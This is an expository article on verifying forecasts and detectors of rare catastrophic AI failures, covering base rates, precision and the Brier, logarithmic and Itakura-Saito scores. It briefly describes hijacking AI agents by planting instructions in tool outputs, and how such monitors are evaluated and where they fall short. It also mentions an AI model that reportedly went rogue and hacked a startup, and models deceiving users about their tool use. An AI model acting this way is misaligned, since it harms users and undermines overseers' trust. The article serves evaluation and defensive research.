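# Scoring forecasts and detectors of rare catastrophic AI failures

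## What is being scored, and why rarity causes trouble

Forecast verification measures how good forecasts were by comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists developed many of its methods, and much the same arithmetic applies to medical screening tests. AI developers and researchers now want something similar for catastrophic failures of AI systems. These include misuse, where people use a system to do harm on a large scale, and loss of control, where a system acts outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. Such events are so rare that ordinary measures of quality become misleading. If something happens in one case out of a thousand, a person who always answers "no" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every event.

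### Probabilities, warnings and rankings

"Prediction" can mean a probability, a warning or a ranking, and a measure built for one of these may make no sense for another.

A probability forecast, written f, is a stated chance that an event will occur. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In the institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause the deaths of over 10% of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. Whether or not the epidemic happens in 2028, that one outcome cannot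 show whether 0.3% was a good forecast, because scoring probabilities takes many forecasts and many outcomes.

A yes/no warning states that a model will fail in a particular way after release, without attaching a number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made predictions close to this kind at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in those replies to predict whether each type would become more or less common after release. In 13 cases where the rate later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and a comparison with an older kind of evaluation was possible, their method predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the older evaluation 7 times.

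A detector gives every case a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in what a tool returns. One monitor they tested, AlignmentCheck, has a second language model read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never gave the agent. In one version, the score for the whole session is the highest probability of "yes" at any step. These scores rank the sessions, and the ranking is good if hijacked sessions tend to score above innocent ones. Setting a threshold turns the ranking into yes/no warnings.

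### The two-by-two table

A yes/no warning can end in four ways. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, write the four counts in terms of the number of cases n and three rates:

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | hits: πHn | false alarms: (1 − π)Fn |
| **No warning** | misses: π(1 − H)n | correct rejections: (1 − π)(1 − F)n |

The base rate π, or prevalence, is the share of cases in which the event occurs. The hit rate H, also called recall, is the share of events that the system flagged, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-events that it flagged, or false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections. F is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false, which divides false alarms by all alerts and has a very different value when events are rare. Some writers also use "hit rate" for the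 proportion of all forecasts that were correct.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real events. Dividing the hits in the table by all the warnings gives

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F).

This formula includes the base rate. H and F are each calculated from a single column of the table, so they do not depend on how many cases fall in the other column. Ferro and Stephenson compare the hit rate to the probability that a medical test is positive for a patient who has the disease, which stays the same however common the disease is. Precision corresponds to the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease, and this does depend on how common the disease is.

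### Finley's tornadoes

The trouble with rare events came to light in 1884. John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, spent March, April and May of that year forecasting tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly for periods of eight hours. In July he published the results, with percentages of correct forecasts above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

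| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Within weeks, a correspondent who signed as "G." wrote in *Science* that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September, G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's data that someone who always forecast no tornado would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

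Finley's forecasts did have some skill, though. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of his cases, so 100 random warnings would have caught about two tornadoes, while his 100 warnings caught 28. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses this result as what is now called the accuracy paradox, in which a forecaster with real information scores lower on proportion correct than one with none.

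Compared with never warning, a warning that comes true turns a miss into a hit and adds one correct forecast, while a false alarm replaces a correct rejection and takes one away. Warnings therefore raise the proportion correct only if more than half of them come true, meaning precision is above 50%. Finley's precision was 28%. With 28 hits and 72 false alarms, he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than he would have made by never warning.

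A bar of 50% is very hard to clear when events are rare, and there is seldom a good reason to set it there. Proportion correct treats a missed tornado and a needless warning as equally bad, but almost everyone who lives in the path of tornadoes would consider the miss worse. Ebert and Milne quote Murphy's earlier observation that forecasters of rare and severe events tend to warn too often because people consider a miss the worse mistake. Finley's 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes fit that pattern. The difference in harm between a miss and a needless warning is even greater when the event is an AI catastrophe.

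So proportion correct should be replaced, but the right replacement was less clear. Finley received very different amounts of credit under the alternatives that Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed within six months.

### A monitor and a million sessions

A monitor for AI agents may face a much lower base rate than Finley did. Take an invented one that flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 1% of innocent ones, so that H = 0.80 and F = 0.01. Let it watch a million sessions, of which attackers have hijacked 1,000 (π = 0.001):

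| | Hijacked | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| **No alert** | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor is right in 98.98% of cases, which is less than the 99.9% accuracy of having no monitor. To match that accuracy while still catching 800 hijackings, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

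The detector's precision is 800 / 10,790, or 7.4%, which means about twelve and a half false alarms for every hit. A security team that checked 10,790 sessions at random would expect to find only 11 of the hijackings, but by following the alerts it finds 800. An alert raises the chance that a session is hijacked from 0.1% to 7.4%. Whether that is good enough depends on what a check costs and how much harm a missed hijacking does, and neither figure is in the table.

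The problem would also be hard to see in a typical test. On a test set in which half the sessions are hijacked, the formula gives the same monitor a precision of 98.8%. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They expect successful hijacks to be a small and unknown fraction of sessions in real use.

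### Proper scoring rules and skill scores

Probability forecasts have their own version of Finley's problem. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is its plain distance from the outcome, |f − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, the average of this penalty is the share of forecasts that were wrong, so it is proportion correct turned upside down. Now let the true probability be q. The expected penalty is

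q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f = q + (1 − 2q)f,

which, for any q below one half, is smallest at f = 0. An expert who believes that the chance of an epidemic is 0.3% expects a penalty of 0.006 for saying so, and 0.003 for saying that it is impossible. The expert does better by hiding the risk.

A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and to John McCarthy, who first stated the condition clearly in 1956. Brier squared the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports f, the expected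 penalty q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² is always smallest at f = q.

Propriety matters even when nobody is being dishonest. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that an improper rule would give no incentive to choose a perfect forecasting system if one were available. A proper rule guarantees that the true probability scores best in the long run. But real forecasters are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data, so someone has to decide which errors matter most.

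A raw score is also hard to read without something to compare it with. Is 96.6% good? A skill score answers by measuring improvement over a reference forecast, as a share of the improvement that a perfect forecast would make:

skill = (A − A_ref) / (A_perfect − A_ref),

where A is the score of the forecasts in question, A_ref that of the reference and A_perfect the best possible. The reference might be a rival system, or simply the long-run frequency of the event. A skill of 1 means perfection, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative number means worse. With proportion correct as the score and "never a tornado" as the reference, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. If the reference is instead a forecaster who issues the same 100 warnings at random, his skill is positive.

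### Where the outcomes come from

All of these measures need outcomes, and catastrophes provide almost none. If the experts' estimate of 0.3% a year is right, the expected wait for the first such epidemic is more than three centuries, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence about the forecast. Loss of control is also hard to score because nobody can safely let it happen to check a prediction. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested its risk score on contained simulations.

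In practice, researchers therefore test their measures on more common, milder failures. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use. One type appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, which is rare but still gives a large developer plenty of cases to count. Researchers also use simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast disasters in a city-building game, then replayed each city 1,000 times from the same starting point. An event with a 1% chance occurs in about ten of those replays, whereas real history would have shown only one outcome. Real incidents also occur, such as the one Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, but they have fallen far short of catastrophe.

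Success on mild failures may not carry over to severe ones. There is some encouraging evidence about rarity itself. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predicted the appearance of undesirable behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousandfold range in the number of queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which builds on that work, identifies where such extrapolation fails. A developer may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs and then release it to billions. If the billions include a rare kind of input that the test set lacked, the forecast will tend to be too low. And if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on the rare ones, nobody can predict the rare behaviour from the common inputs alone.

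## The Brier score at very low probabilities

The Brier score is the average of (f − y)², the squared difference between a forecast and its outcome, so lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures are double those most people use today. He tried the score on ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On today's scale, the forecasts scored 0.095, compared with 0.21 for saying 30% every time and 0.30 for saying 0% every time. Brier remarked that forecasters can't game the score by forecasting only zeros and ones.

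He was right about rain. When an event has a chance of one in a thousand, the same trick costs almost nothing.

### The excess loss

The expected penalty for a forecast f when the true probability is q splits into two parts:

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2qf + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the unpredictability of the event itself. The other term, (f − q)², is zero when f = q and positive everywhere else, so the score is strictly proper. This term is also the Brier score's excess loss, the amount by which the expected loss from forecasting f exceeds the expected loss from forecasting the true probability q.

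Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that the amount a forecast error adds to the expected Brier score depends only on the size of the error. A forecast that is ten percentage points too high adds 0.01, whether the true probability is 10% or 50%. The unavoidable part of the score varies much more. If the true probability rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast matches it exactly, the expected score still worsens by 0.07, seven times the effect of that ten-point error.

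Hoessly's simulations show how this can mislead. He fitted one model of who has osteoporosis (7% of people) and another of who smokes (26%) to American health survey data, treated the fitted risks as the true probabilities, and simulated outcomes from them. Perfect forecasts of smoking had a median score of 0.168, while forecasts of osteoporosis that were all ten percentage points too high got a better (lower) score of 0.064.

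### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy, the historian of Finley's tornadoes, separated these influences in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Put all the cases that received the same forecast into one group. Group k has n_k cases out of N, its forecast was f_k, and the event occurred in a share o_k of its cases. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π).

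The first sum, called reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies, so a high value is bad despite the name. The second, resolution, grows as the forecaster separates riskier cases from safer ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of the formula. Siegert scores the forecasts as issued, then with each forecast replaced by the observed frequency in its group, and then with every forecast replaced by π. Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the first score, because the other terms cancel.

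When events are rare, π(1 − π) is almost equal to π and shrinks towards zero with it. The table gives the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate and of one who always states zero.

| Base rate | Always π | Always 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 30% (Brier's rain) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1.8% (Finley's tornadoes) | 0.0179 | 0.0182 | 0.0003 |
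| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

In the bottom row, both forecasters look very good. A forecaster who always said 1%, ten times the true probability, would also look very good, with a score of 0.00108. At this base rate, only very high forecasts, such as 50% every time, produce a bad raw score.

The Brier score also barely reflects real skill at these probabilities. The invented monitor described earlier caught 800 of 1,000 hijackings in a million sessions, with 9,990 false alarms. Suppose its developer turns its output into perfectly reliable probabilities, 7.4% for a session with an alert and 0.02% for one without. The resolution is then 0.000058 and the Brier score is 0.000941, compared with 0.000999 for always forecasting the base rate. A monitor that catches 80% of hijackings therefore has a Brier skill score of only 5.8%, which is its proportional improvement over the base-rate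 forecast.

Now suppose the developer is overconfident and assigns a probability of 15% to each alert. The sessions are still ranked the same way, and the monitor still finds the same 800 hijackings. But the reliability term rises to 0.000062, which is larger than the resolution term, and the score becomes 0.001003, slightly worse than the 0.001 for stating 0% for all million sessions.

The decomposition also depends on how forecasts are grouped into bins. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, illustrates it with five bins, the lowest covering 0 to 20%. Those bins are sensible for football or rain, but nearly every forecast of a catastrophe would fall in the lowest one, so the resolution would be close to zero even for a forecaster who could tell a 0.01% risk from a 10% risk. Siegert notes that when forecasts within a bin differ, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly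 to the Brier score.

### Why zero beats a forecast above 2q

The 15% alerts did worse than silence for a general reason. A forecast of zero has an excess loss of q². A forecast f has (f − q)². Zero therefore has the better expected score whenever

(f − q)² > q², which for positive f means f > 2q.

A forecast more than double the true probability has a worse expected Brier score than a forecast of zero. The alerts had a true probability of 7.4%, so a forecast of 15%, just over twice that, scores slightly worse than zero would.

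Jewson (2004) made this his main argument against the score in *The problem with the Brier score*. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0% scores 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. Jewson calls the first forecast a disaster, because the event proves it wrong one time in ten, and the second a reasonable attempt. He considered the problem more striking for rarer events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, state the same rule and examine it at q = 0.001. They chose this value because it is comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck.

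When the true probability is 0.001, a forecaster who says 0.0001, a tenfold underestimate, has an excess loss of 0.0009², or 0.81 millionths. A forecaster who says 0.003, a threefold overestimate, has an excess loss of 0.002², or 4 millionths. The Brier score therefore ranks the tenfold underestimate as the better forecast, while the logarithmic score reverses the order.

In a thousand cases, one event is expected. When it happens, the forecaster who said 0.003 scores 0.0058 better than the other, because 0.003 is slightly closer to 1. In each of the 999 cases without an event, that forecaster scores about 0.000009 worse, because 0.003 is further from 0. These losses add up to 0.0090, which is more than the 0.0058 gained from the event.

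*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) shows that an overestimate and an underestimate of the same absolute size have the same expected Brier score. But near zero there is very little room to underestimate. If the true risk is 0.1%, the lowest possible forecast, 0%, has an expected score only one millionth worse than a forecast of 0.1%, while a forecast of 1% is 81 millionths worse. The Brier score can therefore penalize overestimates of a rare catastrophe much more than underestimates, even though underestimating is the worse mistake.

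### Whose decisions the score measures

Whether the underestimate is the better forecast depends on what people do with it. Suppose each person takes a precaution when the forecast passes a threshold, which they set by how bad they consider a miss relative to a needless precaution. Someone who considers a miss 999 times as bad should act at any probability above 0.1%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates an old result that the Brier score measures the average loss from such decisions if the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) points out that a threshold of 90% then counts as much as one of 5%, even for a person who uses only one of them.

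A wrong forecast harms only the people whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability, since everyone else acts as they would have on a correct forecast. When the true probability is 0.1%, the forecast of 0.01% leads people in a band 0.09 percentage points wide to skip a precaution they should have taken. The forecast of 0.3% leads people in a band 0.2 points wide to take one they did not need. If thresholds are evenly spread, the second forecast does more harm because it misleads more people and some of them make larger mistakes.

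That even spread is hard to defend for catastrophes. Someone who considers a miss 1,999 times as bad as a needless precaution should take the precaution when the probability is above 0.05%. The forecast of 0.3% correctly leads that person to take it, while the forecast of 0.01% wrongly leads them to skip it.

Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the ordinary score includes trade-offs no clinician would consider. In response, Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over thresholds somebody might plausibly use. This solves the problem here only if the range of thresholds is very narrow. Limiting thresholds to between 0 and 0.1% reverses the order of the two forecasts, but limiting them to between 0 and 1% does not, because both bands lie inside that range.

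### Rare questions in a mixed set

Forecasting benchmarks usually average the score over many questions, so the rare events hardly affect the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half with a base rate of 50% and half with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly, which lowers its score on the 5% questions from 0.0475 to 0, but it knows only the base rate for the 50% questions and scores 0.25 on them. Its average is 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.1, so it ranks above the first, because lower scores are better.

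The second forecaster's gain is perhaps more impressive than it looks, since getting from 0.25 to 0.15 requires reliably sorting the coin flips into questions with an 82% chance and questions with an 18% chance. But the first forecaster has done something much harder and cannot do any better. A 5% base rate is also not very rare. At 0.1%, perfect foresight about all 50 rare questions would improve the average by 0.0005, and a rival could match that by lowering their score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.249.

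The questions also strongly affect Brier scores on real benchmarks. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores on its main panel to the question and 0.5% to the language model answering it. The second figure is shaky because there were only seven models, but the imbalance was similar on all three question pools. The paper recommends scoring different kinds of question separately.

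Adjusting the Brier score for question difficulty makes it fairer to compare forecasters who answered different questions, but it does not widen the small gap between the scores of a perfect forecast of a rare event and an ignorant one. The adjustment shifts the score on each question by an estimate of how hard that question is, and everyone who answers the question gets the same shift. ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions about the real world, used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score as its official measure until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

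Averaging rare and common questions separately helps more. Lee and colleagues use the Brier excess only for questions with a true probability between 5% and 95%, and switch to a logarithmic measure below 5%. Using the Brier score within the rare group would still be a problem if some of its events were much rarer than others. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the chance that a model will produce a particular word or word fragment, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. If an estimate is double the true probability q, its excess loss is q². Doubling the largest of those probabilities therefore adds as much loss as doubling 100 million of the smallest, so an unweighted average would barely reflect errors on the rarest failures.

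### Which complaints survive

Some criticisms of the Brier score come from misreading it. Raw scores from data sets with different base rates cannot be compared. Hoessly lists comparing them among the common misconceptions, but he defends comparing scores on the same cases. He also rejects the idea that a score near π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, shows that a model is useless. Even perfect forecasts will score about that much if every case's true risk is close to the average. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model is perfect either, because a forecaster who rules out every catastrophe will score exactly 0 until one occurs.

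The score also has an advantage when surprises are possible, because the penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1. Serafini and colleagues warn that logarithmic scores have no such limit, so a few observations can decide a comparison. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, however good their other forecasts were.

The same limit also caps the damage from a wrongly recorded outcome, but does not remove it. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool decided how questions had turned out. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and the true probability is 0.1%, most recorded events did not happen, and a forecast of about 1.1% has the best expected Brier score.

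A forecaster who believes the probability of an event is 0.1% gets the best expected Brier score by stating 0.1%, and a forecast of zero has a worse expected score than any forecast between 0 and 0.2%. Jewson's argument that the score encourages forecasters to state very small or zero probabilities is therefore wrong for forecasters who know what they believe. His objection does hold for comparisons between two wrong forecasts, like those in his examples, because a proper score guarantees only that the true probability has a better expected score than either of them. Nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophic risk, so every comparison is of this kind. Hoessly, who defends the score, concedes that it ranks 0% above 25% when the true probability is 10%, which may not match human judgement.

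The Brier score also gives forecasters very little incentive to be honest. An expert who believes the chance of an epidemic is 0.3% but reports zero expects to lose only nine millionths of a point compared with reporting 0.3%. Almost any other motive, such as not wanting to sound alarmist, could outweigh that.

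## Scores that measure relative error

When an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.01% is too low by a factor of ten, and a forecast of 0.3% is too high by a factor of three. The Brier score ranks the 0.01% forecast first because it depends only on the differences, which are 0.09 and 0.2 percentage points. Other proper scores depend mainly on the factor by which a forecast is wrong, so they rank the 0.3% forecast first.

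### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Subtracting the expected score of someone who forecasts q leaves the excess loss:

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when f = q and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

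For q = 0.001, the forecast of 0.003 has an excess loss of −0.00110 + 0.00200 = 0.00090 nats, and the forecast of 0.0001 has a larger excess loss of 0.00230 − 0.00090 = 0.00140 nats. In a thousand cases with one event, the higher forecast scores 3.40 nats better than the lower one on the event and a total of 2.90 nats worse on the other 999 cases.

The logarithmic score also makes the errors easier to see. Even the true probability has an expected logarithmic score of 0.0079 here. The tenfold underestimate makes that score 18% worse, but the expected Brier score only 0.08% worse.

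When q and f are both small, the excess loss is close to

q(r − ln r − 1), where r = f/q.

The reversal has a limit. By this formula, a tenfold overestimate (1%) has an excess loss of 0.0067 nats, nearly five times that of the tenfold underestimate (0.01%). Any forecast more than about 3.7 times the true probability scores worse than that underestimate.

Machete compared errors of equal absolute size, for which the logarithmic score does penalise overestimates of a rare event less than underestimates. If the true probability is 0.1%, forecasts of 0.01% and 0.19% are both off by 0.09 percentage points, but their excess losses are 0.00140 and 0.00026. Machete recommends the score for UK drought forecasts, where too low a probability could lead water companies to be lax about water use. But people who consider a tenfold underestimate worse than a tenfold overestimate need a different score.

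### Zeros, floors and wrong records

Some critics object to this score's infinite penalty for ruling out an event that then happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the complaint that under this score "wrongly describing something extremely improbable as having zero probability is an unforgivable sin".

The penalty is easy to defend when a person is forecasting catastrophes, since hardly anyone could justify ruling one out completely. But computer programs often produce estimates of zero. A program that runs a model on 65,536 random inputs and finds no failures will estimate the failure rate at exactly zero.

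A common fix is clipping, which raises any forecast below a chosen floor to that floor before scoring it. The score then depends on the floor. Suppose a forecaster says zero when the true probability is 0.1%. The excess loss is 0.0059 nats with a floor of 0.0001% and 0.0014 nats with a floor of 0.01%. With a floor of 0.1% it is zero, because the clipped forecast equals the true probability. Clipping also hides differences between forecasts below the floor, so with a floor of 1%, forecasts of 0.5%, 0.1% and zero all get the same score.

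Wrongly recorded outcomes cause another problem. If someone records an event that did not happen, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets a log score penalty of 13.8 nats, while the Brier score would add at most 1. Over a thousand questions, that one mistake adds 0.0138 to the average log score, which is more than the expected score of a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 0.1% chance.

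Paleka and colleagues prove that, because of such mistakes, reporting something other than the true probability can improve a forecaster's expected score. In their model, true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the recorded outcome is wrong for a share η of questions. A forecaster who knows every true probability can then improve the expected score by never reporting a probability below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1/(1 + 2η). With 1% of records wrong, the lower limit is just under 2%. The gain is only 0.0002 nats, because few questions in the model have probabilities near 0 or 1.

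The effect is much larger on a set that contains only rare events. If every event has a true probability of 0.1% and 1% of records are wrong, the honest forecast of 0.1% scores 0.016 nats worse than a forecast of 1.1%. That is more than thirty times the difference in score between the forecasts of 0.01% and 0.3% when the records are right.

### The Itakura-Saito loss

The factor q in front of the approximate formula means that the same relative error counts for less when the event is rarer. If a set contains events with chances of one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a tenfold error on the more common kind adds 10,000 times as much to the logarithmic score. The Itakura-Saito loss, named after two engineers who worked on telephone speech in the 1960s, removes that dependence:

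q/f − ln(q/f) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the forecast. For q = 0.001, the forecast of 0.0001 has a loss of 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70, and the forecast of 0.003 has a loss of 0.33 + 1.10 − 1 = 0.43. The underestimate's loss is more than 15 times the overestimate's, compared with about 1.6 times under the logarithmic score. Both losses would be the same for a one-in-a-billion event if the forecasts were wrong by the same factors.

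Wu and Hilton (2024) used this loss in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* to compare ways of estimating how often a language model will produce a very rare output. They tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish word fragments. The rare event was the model picking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

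Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss because it is proper and depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. They did not want a method's results on the most probable tokens to decide the comparison. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10⁹⁰. The squared error is only about 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura-Saito loss is 206.

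Two of their methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output likely and then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses only ordinary inputs. It splits the model's internal activations on these inputs into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. This turns 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

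On the four-layer model, the two importance sampling methods had average losses of 1.48 and 1.92, QLD had 2.16, and the best constant guess had 2.62. The order was the same when Wu and Hilton used the squared difference between logarithms, a measure that is not proper.

But many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the Itakura-Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens. The published losses are for these corrected estimates. A developer with a new model could not make the same correction, because it requires knowing the true probabilities.

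### Which decisions the scores weigh

The Brier, logarithmic and Itakura-Saito scores are all built in the same way. Take a person who acts when the forecast passes a threshold t. On a suitable scale, a needless precaution costs this person t and a miss costs 1 − t. If the true probability is q, acting costs (1 − q)t on average and not acting costs q(1 − t). The difference is q − t, so a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold costs the person the distance between q and t. Adding up these costs over all the thresholds between the true probability and the forecast, each with a weight w(t), gives the excess loss:

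excess loss = ∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, from t = q to t = f.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes/no events has this form. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses the result to identify each score with its weight function.

The formula implies that the slope of any excess loss with respect to f is (f − q)w(f), so dividing the slope by f − q gives the weight w(f).

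- For the Brier score, the slope of (f − q)² is 2(f − q), and the weight is 2 everywhere.
- For the logarithmic score, the slope is −q/f + (1 − q)/(1 − f), which equals (f − q)/(f(1 − f)). The weight is 1/(f(1 − f)).
- For the Itakura-Saito loss, the slope is 1/f − q/f², which equals (f − q)/f². The weight is 1/f².

The last column of this table gives the true probability at which forecasts of 0.01% and 0.3% have the same expected score. If the true probability is higher than that, the 0.3% forecast has the better expected score.

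| Score | Weight at t = 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% | Forecasts tie at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.155% |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 101 | 1,001 | 0.085% |
| Itakura-Saito | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.035% |

A true probability of 0.1% lies between the first two of these ties, which is why the Brier and logarithmic scores disagree.

Near zero, the logarithmic weight is close to 1/t, so thresholds between 0.01% and 0.1% have the same total weight as thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The lower band has ten times the weight of the higher one under the Itakura-Saito loss, and a tenth of its weight under the Brier score. The weights also explain the infinite penalties. A forecast of zero leads everyone with a threshold between 0 and q to make the wrong decision, and the weighted loss summed over that band is infinite for the logarithmic and Itakura-Saito weights. *Every pooling rule has its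 world* (2026) notes that the logarithmic weights have an infinite total, so they cannot be the shares of any real population of decision makers.

A score can also be built for a single decision. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes a weight function with one spike, representing one threshold with its own penalties for misses and false alarms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) fixes the relative penalty for the two mistakes and varies the base rate, so the weights represent the range of conditions in which people might use a forecasting system.

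### A score with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu turned the weight function into something an evaluator can set. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss uses the weight

w(t) = (t + ε)^(−α),

where α controls how steeply the weight rises towards zero and ε is a very small positive number. With ε = 0, setting α = 0 gives half the Brier excess and α = 2 gives exactly the Itakura-Saito loss. Setting α = 1 gives the approximate formula for the logarithmic score at small probabilities.

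The value of α determines whether underestimates or overestimates receive the larger penalty. The table gives the loss for a tenfold error in each direction, with ε = 0. Each loss is divided by q^(2 − α) so that it doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (half Brier) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1 (logarithmic, rare events) | 6.70 | 1.40 |
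| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura-Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

At α = 1.5, the score penalizes overestimating by a given factor as much as underestimating by that factor. The logarithmic score penalizes overestimates more, and the Itakura-Saito loss penalizes underestimates more, to the same degree.

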